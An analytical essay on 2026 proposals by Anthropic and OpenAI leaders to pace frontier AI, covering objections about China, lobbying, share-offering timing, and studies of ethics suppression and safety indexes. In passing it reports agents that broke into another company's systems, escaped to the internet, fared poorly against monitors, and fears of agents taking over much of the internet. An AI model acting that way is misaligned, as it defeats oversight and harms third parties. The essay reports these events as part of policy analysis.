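Both companies were discussing a slowdown before the July incident. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in early June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine.

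In late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for pacing, because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

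Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September 6 essay, "An Alien Mind", that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

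He proposed three steps. Labs would first admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to taking on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

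On November 22, Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better ways to monitor them. He did not say where the first limit should be.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Stanciuc reports OpenAI figures that put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and the company's latest models below 0.8. Standard perplexity cannot go below 1, so these figures must be on a different scale, presumably a logarithmic one.

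Perplexity is appealing because it gives one number for any language model, provided that every lab uses the same test text and none has trained on it. But it mainly measures the effects of pretraining. Both OpenAI and Anthropic traced their models' bad behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable as an agent without making it much better at predicting text. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still produce the kind of agent that caused the pauses. Pachocki's plan would have to rely on its "other tests" to detect such an agent.

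Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals on November 30. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait that doesn't apply to safety research.

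If a lab needs four months to turn each model into a stronger successor, and any wait is added to that time, waiting 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 12%. Waiting 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 50% to 75%.

On the same day, OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", by Altman and Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safeguards improve. They also propose that a lab pass each capability threshold only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model, which is demanding given how Astra did against its monitors.

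| Proposal | Who would set limits | What they would measure | Who would enforce them | What the company already does alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Left open; the US government would support an international effort | Left open | Left open | The letter commits no company to anything |
| Pachocki, November | The labs, by agreement | Perplexity and other tests | The labs would check each other's safety claims | OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores |
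| Amodei, September and November | A government agency, under a new law | Capabilities, set against safety and security | Regulators who could block training as well as release | Anthropic admits evaluators, waits 14 days and has delayed one training run |
| Altman and Brockman, November | The labs, through shared standards, with society deciding how far to go | Perplexity, other tests and ease of monitoring | They name nobody | OpenAI trains its frontier models offline and can halt them within 35 seconds |

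Amodei's proposal is the only one of the four that says who could force a lab to stop. OpenAI had backed mandatory national rules in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), so it presumably does not want to rely on goodwill alone. But the November post does not say who would enforce a shared standard. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and they still would not know if nobody enforced them.

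### The argument that China will not pause

The Trump administration's main objection is that American restraint would give China the lead. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Trump rejected Amodei's call on similar grounds.

Amodei accepts part of this. He opposes a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He replies that the American lead leaves room for caution, and that export controls on chips can preserve that lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI development.

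Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The United States could absorb one such delay, but repeated delays are harder to defend. With the four-month cycle above, waits of 60 to 90 days would total six to nine months over three generations of models. If Chinese labs did not slow down, most or all of the lead could be gone in under two years.

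Bessent's argument is therefore a weak objection to the pauses companies have made, but a serious one to a long American slowdown that China does not join. It also depends on the leader staying in control of the technology. If American labs lost control of their own models, their lead over China would be worth very little and might make the resulting accident worse.

Export controls could preserve the lead for longer, but they make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai think any pause would need both countries to take part. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while winning its cooperation, which gives Chinese officials a reason to treat the request for cooperation as a cover for the restrictions. The two governments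 have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Who should decide

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but thinks he should not have so much power. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, but an evaluator who depends on the lab's permission has no such backing. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the lab. He thinks the result would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading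 accounts.

Experience so far partly supports him. Anthropic's redactions weakened METR's report, and OpenAI's evaluators got less access than Altman had promised. But METR published an uncomfortable finding about how fast Anthropic was moving, which the public would not otherwise have known.

In the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. By November, he wanted a regulator that could block Anthropic's own training runs, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf therefore goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself.

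Some members of Congress thought the September plan was too weak. Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law. Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents. Lieu's request was a good one, because an evaluator's warning is not much use if nobody can act on it quickly, as OpenAI found on September 20.

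### Lobbying and protection from competitors

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to a long history of technology companies saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. In a statement published around the same time, Lehane said OpenAI would support state safety laws until Congress acts. This partly answers the criticism, but it does not explain why the company resisted audits, which are close to what Altman promised to accept voluntarily.

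In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead promised to change the language on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

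The essay is much stricter than the draft. A generous explanation is that Anthropic asked Congress for what it thought could pass and the public for what it really wanted. A less generous one is that the draft shows what the company would settle for. As with earlier bills, the legislation Anthropic supports once Congress is considering a specific text will be better evidence of its position than either document.

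Others suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were not faking their concern. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) made the charge in economic terms, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors can.

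A sincere person can still propose a rule that helps his own company, so the economic charge depends on which companies the rules would burden most. Secure computing clusters and resident evaluators cost a lot whatever a lab's size, so requiring them favours rich companies. A mandatory wait does the opposite, because it gives other labs time to catch up with the one that has just built the strongest model. Amodei's proposed law would also cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. The companies with most reason to complain are the very few that are about to reach the frontier with less money.

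The charge therefore applies to parts of the proposals but not to their central idea. The leaders could also be both self-interested and right, as the economic models of the race suggest.

### The timing before share offerings

At the start of June, Anthropic filed confidentially to list its shares, and three days later it published its first call for an option to pause. It sold shares in November for $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, and announced its training delay eleven days after trading began. The Tech Trenches critic lists these dates but admits he cannot prove that anyone planned the timing. Karpf argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

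Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report relayed in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They evidently did not think the warnings were good for business, which casts doubt on the suspicion that frightening warnings help a company by making its product sound powerful and its managers responsible. Another investor found the warnings credible and doubted that anyone else in the industry would speak so frankly.

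Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the rise is poor evidence of whether restraint cost the company money. Investors had known about a delay since October, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding them to its global indexes.

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is the better evidence of a sacrifice, because the company badly needs capital. But Altman's stated reason may not be the only one. By mid-September OpenAI had identified about two dozen cases of misbehaving agents, and its review was still months from complete. That would have made it hard to describe its risks accurately to investors.

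### Ethics or a reaction to accidents

OpenAI paused mainly in reaction to accidents. It stopped work in July after its models had broken into another company's systems, and again in September after one had reached the internet. Roon, a well-known commentator on X whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the first pauses a possible success for the staff letter, then added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Pausing after an accident does show concern for safety, but it also protects the company from another accident.

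OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate but argued that more researchers would have left if it had not paused. Customers and governments had reason to avoid a company whose agents kept attacking other people's computers.

Two of OpenAI's decisions fit this explanation less well. In August, the company restricted work on Astra because of test results, although Astra had not taken part in the break-in. In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers objected, which was the closest the episode came to an ethical concern stopping a launch. Both decisions came after the July incident had made the company more cautious, so it is impossible to know whether the same results and objections would have led to the same decisions a year earlier.

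Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest case of restraint in advance, since no incident forced it. Part of the delay also served the company directly, because its model weights are its most valuable property and any business might delay a project to protect such property from theft. The time Anthropic is spending on alignment is harder to explain as self-interest.

The labs mostly gave up research time and kept their products on sale. If they valued reaching AGI first above everything else, they would have protected training and sacrificed products instead. Anthropic did this only in part, when it moved its product engineers. The labs' choice is some evidence that they are less willing to give up customers and revenue than their chance of reaching AGI first. But the accidents happened in training and testing, so pausing that work would also do the most good.

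Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than imposing a fixed delay. By that measure, OpenAI's first pause was too short, since another agent got out a month after the company announced its new controls. So far, each company that paused has also decided for itself when it had done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

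## What comparisons, interviews and counts show across the industry

Disputes at AI labs usually become public because somebody resigns, sues or leaks a document, so the famous ones are a biased sample. Journalists seldom hear about a reviewer who asks for two more weeks and gets them. Other disputes stay secret because the people involved signed agreements or feared for their jobs. Researchers have tried to gather evidence more evenly by asking the same questions about many companies, interviewing staff who never made the news and counting what companies publish.

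### Ethics suppression at four companies

Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to explain how oversight that exists on paper loses its effect, which he calls ethics suppression. He distinguishes this from ethics washing, the use of ethical language or structures to improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. A company is ethics washing if it sets up an ethics board to impress regulators and never consults it. Under ethics suppression, a company may hire capable reviewers, read their reports with concern and still launch on the original date every time. Its commitment may be sincere, but its reviewers have no power. The distinction is useful because outsiders can look at whether reviewers have power without guessing anyone's motives.

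Frimpong describes five ways in which reviewers lose influence:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers can advise, but they cannot challenge or stop a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves less time for review, which becomes a formality.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** managers put speed and technical leadership first.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineering, legal, policy, security and product staff each handle part of a problem, and nobody clearly answers for all of it.
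- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company publicises its ethics work but gives it little say inside.

The first and last are hard to tell apart, and the third nearly restates the problem. Time and fragmentation are more useful because each suggests a remedy. Frimpong recommends minimum testing periods and a formal route for unresolved objections, with reviewers who can delay a launch.

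He read policies, public statements, press reports and academic work on each company, and sorted the evidence by ethics structures, their authority, competitive pressure, the staff's ability to escalate concerns, and the outcome. He found visible ethics programmes with limited authority at all four companies, and no open rejection of ethics at any of them. This fits the claim that reviewers lack power better than the claim that developers despise ethics, though companies would be unlikely to express such contempt publicly.

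Frimpong acknowledges that he coded everything alone, relied on public secondary sources and interviewed nobody. His choice of companies is a bigger problem. He picked ones that faced strong competition and already had known disputes over ethics, so every case had both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. To show that competition weakens reviewers, he would also have needed companies that faced little competition, or one that faced strong competition but whose reviewers kept their power.

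Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, but still took the company as a sign that mature governance does not remove the risk. This is a further weakness, because a theory that fits even a company with little evidence of conflict is hard to refute. He also does not use the recorded meeting in which a Microsoft vice president blamed the breakup of the ethics team on pressure from the top, which is better evidence than anything he cites about the company. His study provides useful terms and a list of things to check, but it does not measure how common ethics suppression is or establish what causes it.

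### What ethics staff said in interviews

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them.

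The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly, but had difficulties because of how the companies organised work. One recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Reviews went better when they started at the design stage.

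Targets were a second difficulty. A researcher at a company that made its money from users' engagement had to show that leaving a product unrestricted would cost more than restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers who agreed to test a model for fairness asked what score it needed, say 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. (Jen Gennai suggested the same two figures when Google was hurrying to release Bard.) Ethics staff also had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships, so frequent reorganisations made their work harder; one intern had three bosses in three months.

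As a result, people who delayed a launch risked their own careers, while nobody at the top gained by supporting them. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch one day and have to become a whistleblower without protection. When people leave or stay silent because of these risks, a company can lose their objections without overruling them. Interviewees thought the burden fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

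Some staff adapted by changing their language. One said she hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead told them she was there to help make a better product. This probably works better for faults that annoy customers than for faults that harm other people.

Interviews with 25 volunteers cannot show how often such things happen. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while those with the most to lose may have refused. Ali and colleagues spoke to only four people who worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, so product teams' views are poorly represented. One of the study's four researchers worked at Google. But the interviews show how objections can fail at companies where few people are hostile to ethics, which a count of policies would miss.

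A year earlier, *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) reported interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American start-ups in fields such as healthcare, business analytics and fitness. The entrepreneurs valued careful science, but many investors and clients either could not judge it or cared more about the business. The entrepreneurs therefore advertised their products as "AI", a term they privately thought vague, and resented competitors who did the same. They still tried to keep their methods rigorous.

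Founders have some reason to describe themselves as more scrupulous than their advertising. Winecoff and Watkins also asked mainly about how companies build and describe AI, not about objections to a launch. Still, the start-ups' need for money affected what they told the public, even though they were not competing to build AGI.

Both studies are now dated. Ali and colleagues made their observations in 2022 and published in June 2023, so they mostly describe the industry before the rush that followed ChatGPT. Their interviewees described pressure from launch dates, revenue and engagement, which points to ordinary product competition. The race to AGI therefore did not create these obstacles, though it may have made them worse.

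### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's nonprofit, publishes report cards on the labs. The latest, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit.

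The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the six areas. The table shows this calculation for Anthropic, with the grades from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) for comparison.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 | Value of the July grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | 2.3 |
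| Current harms | C+ | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B− | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ | 3.3 |

The six July values add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55. The published score is 2.66, apparently because the institute averages the exact numbers and rounds them down to letters only for display. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C on the scorecard for the same reason, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

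Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. These grades are low by the experts' own standards, but they are not evidence of decline.

Comparing the two editions gives a little more evidence of change. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66, and Google DeepMind's fell from 2.08 to 2.01. xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65, mostly because of lower grades for governance and information sharing. Part of that drop may be because xAI, for the first time, did not answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Between the editions, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

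Between the two editions, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, yet its safety framework grade rose. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, with outside checks on whether the company follows it. A company can evidently raise its grade by documenting its procedures better, even if it promises less.

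Seven experts assessed nine companies, and their comments on who can stop a release are more useful than the grades. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they found that xAI's framework named no decision-maker. They also noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. Frimpong raises the same questions of authority and timing.

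The Future of Life Institute openly aims to create reputational pressure that offsets the competitive pressure to put profit first. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still test its models well. The evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses.

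### Counting disclosures and promises

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) leaves less to the reviewer's judgement. It gives companies a point for each of 100 things they disclose adequately about their main model, such as the source of its training data or the energy used to train it. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average for 13 companies was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

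The fall in scores is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. It also scored companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. Comparing only companies from the previous edition removes the effect of these additions. Of those companies, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. If the harder questions lowered every score by about five points, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral still became less open. That equal effect is an assumption, since a new question can lower one company's score more than another's. The change is clearer at AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

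Wan and colleagues think the scores vary widely because companies value transparency to different degrees, rather than because of a pressure that affects all of them. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, while the best-known frontier labs fall in the middle, which counts against the idea that competition forces every AI company into secrecy. The AGI race is also a poor explanation for the lowest scores, since Midjourney, an image-generation company, did no better than xAI. However, a company that discloses more may not show more restraint, since it could publish its energy use and still ignore every reviewer.

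In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the eight commitments they signed up to, which the US government negotiated in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and checked these against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83%, the highest score. Apple met four, or 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

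Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%. Two people each guessing "yes" about half the time would agree on roughly half the answers, so the questions left a good deal to judgement. Wang and colleagues settled the disagreements by discussion and blame them on the vague wording of the commitments.

One question is especially relevant because the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To score the point, a company had to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection did. Google earned the point because it had written that it builds trust and safety assessments into launches and lets its teams block malicious users. The researchers chose to exclude leaks and press reports, so the account of Google launching Bard over its reviewers'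 objections could not count against it. A company could therefore score the point with weak reviewers it described well, or miss it with strong reviewers it had not documented.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. If racing simply made companies careless about their promises, the frontier labs should have done worst, though they may have scored higher because they have more staff to write things down. Wang and colleagues measured only once, with no baseline from before the commitments, so they cannot tell whether the promises changed companies' behaviour.

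### What companies study and what they leave out

A company's research output shows which risks it is willing to investigate in public. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. They used an AI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and searched titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks. They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

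Safety and reliability were the subject of 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so by this measure the labs do not neglect safety research. But the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and their attention to bias declined over the period. Strauss and colleagues found that only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (about 4%) dealt with high-risk uses or with harms such as misinformation, invented facts and copyright violations, compared with 217 of the universities' 3,578 (about 6%).

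The companies produced very few papers on some subjects. They produced the equivalent of nine on medicine and eight on misinformation, compared with 53 on each from the universities. The companies produced six on behavioural risks such as persuasion, flattery and addiction, and none of those covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The count ends in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

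Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and the researchers did not count system cards. Companies also do research that they do not publish, and Strauss and colleagues cite evidence that Google DeepMind may have begun withholding papers for competitive reasons. A low count therefore shows that outsiders have little to read, but not that the companies failed to study the subject. The shortage of published work matters because only the companies have full records of how people use their models.

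In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed (2024) summarises a related study, written with three colleagues, that compares AI companies' research on ethical, social and legal questions with their mainstream AI research. They found the companies' work on responsible AI narrow in both depth and range. Their finding differs from the 16% figure partly because Strauss and colleagues' definition of safety research includes technical work on reliability and alignment, which can protect people but also makes a better product.

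Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. Companies have commercial reasons not to publicise harm from their own products, and a philosophy focused on existential risk has drawn researchers towards dangers inside the model. A lab might therefore publish much the same papers whether it expects AGI soon or is protecting its sales. Commercial motives cannot fully explain the gaps, because universities don't sell chatbots and still only 6% of their papers were on these subjects. Universities' lack of access to companies' data may explain some of that.

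### More safety work, but not necessarily more power

Safety work has grown in absolute terms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists new safety benchmarks, more organisations with responsible AI policies and government safety institutes in more countries. By mid-2026, five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published safety frameworks, which no lab had before 2023. This activity is evidence against the claim that the labs have simply abandoned safety.

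But Stanford HAI also concluded that the growth is not keeping pace with AI deployment. Suppose a lab doubles its reviewers from 20 to 40 while its releases rise from 5 a year to 20. It can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety staff, although each release gets half as many reviewers. More reviewers also don't necessarily have more authority, as Google's launch of Bard showed.

Competition may explain some of the growth. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms by hand and matched them with the firms' job advertisements, academic papers and patents. They argue that AI scientists strongly favour responsible practices, so companies commit to principles to hire them. This gives Dario Amodei's "race to the top" some support beyond his own anecdotes about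 recruiting. But a statement of principles is easy to make, and adopting one only to impress applicants is ethics washing.

None of these counts can properly separate the effects of the race to AGI from those of ordinary competition, because frontier labs face both at once. Evidence from companies outside the race suggests that ordinary commercial pressure can produce many of the problems that critics blame on the race, though the race may also contribute to them.

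A better test would use dated records of every objection at several labs, including those that reviewers won, and check whether reviewers lose more often in the weeks after a rival's launch. It would also have to compare products with models used only for the lab's own research, where there are no customers to lose. The labs probably have much of this information in launch reviews and internal messages, but so far outsiders have seen only fragments from leaks, lawsuits and resignations.
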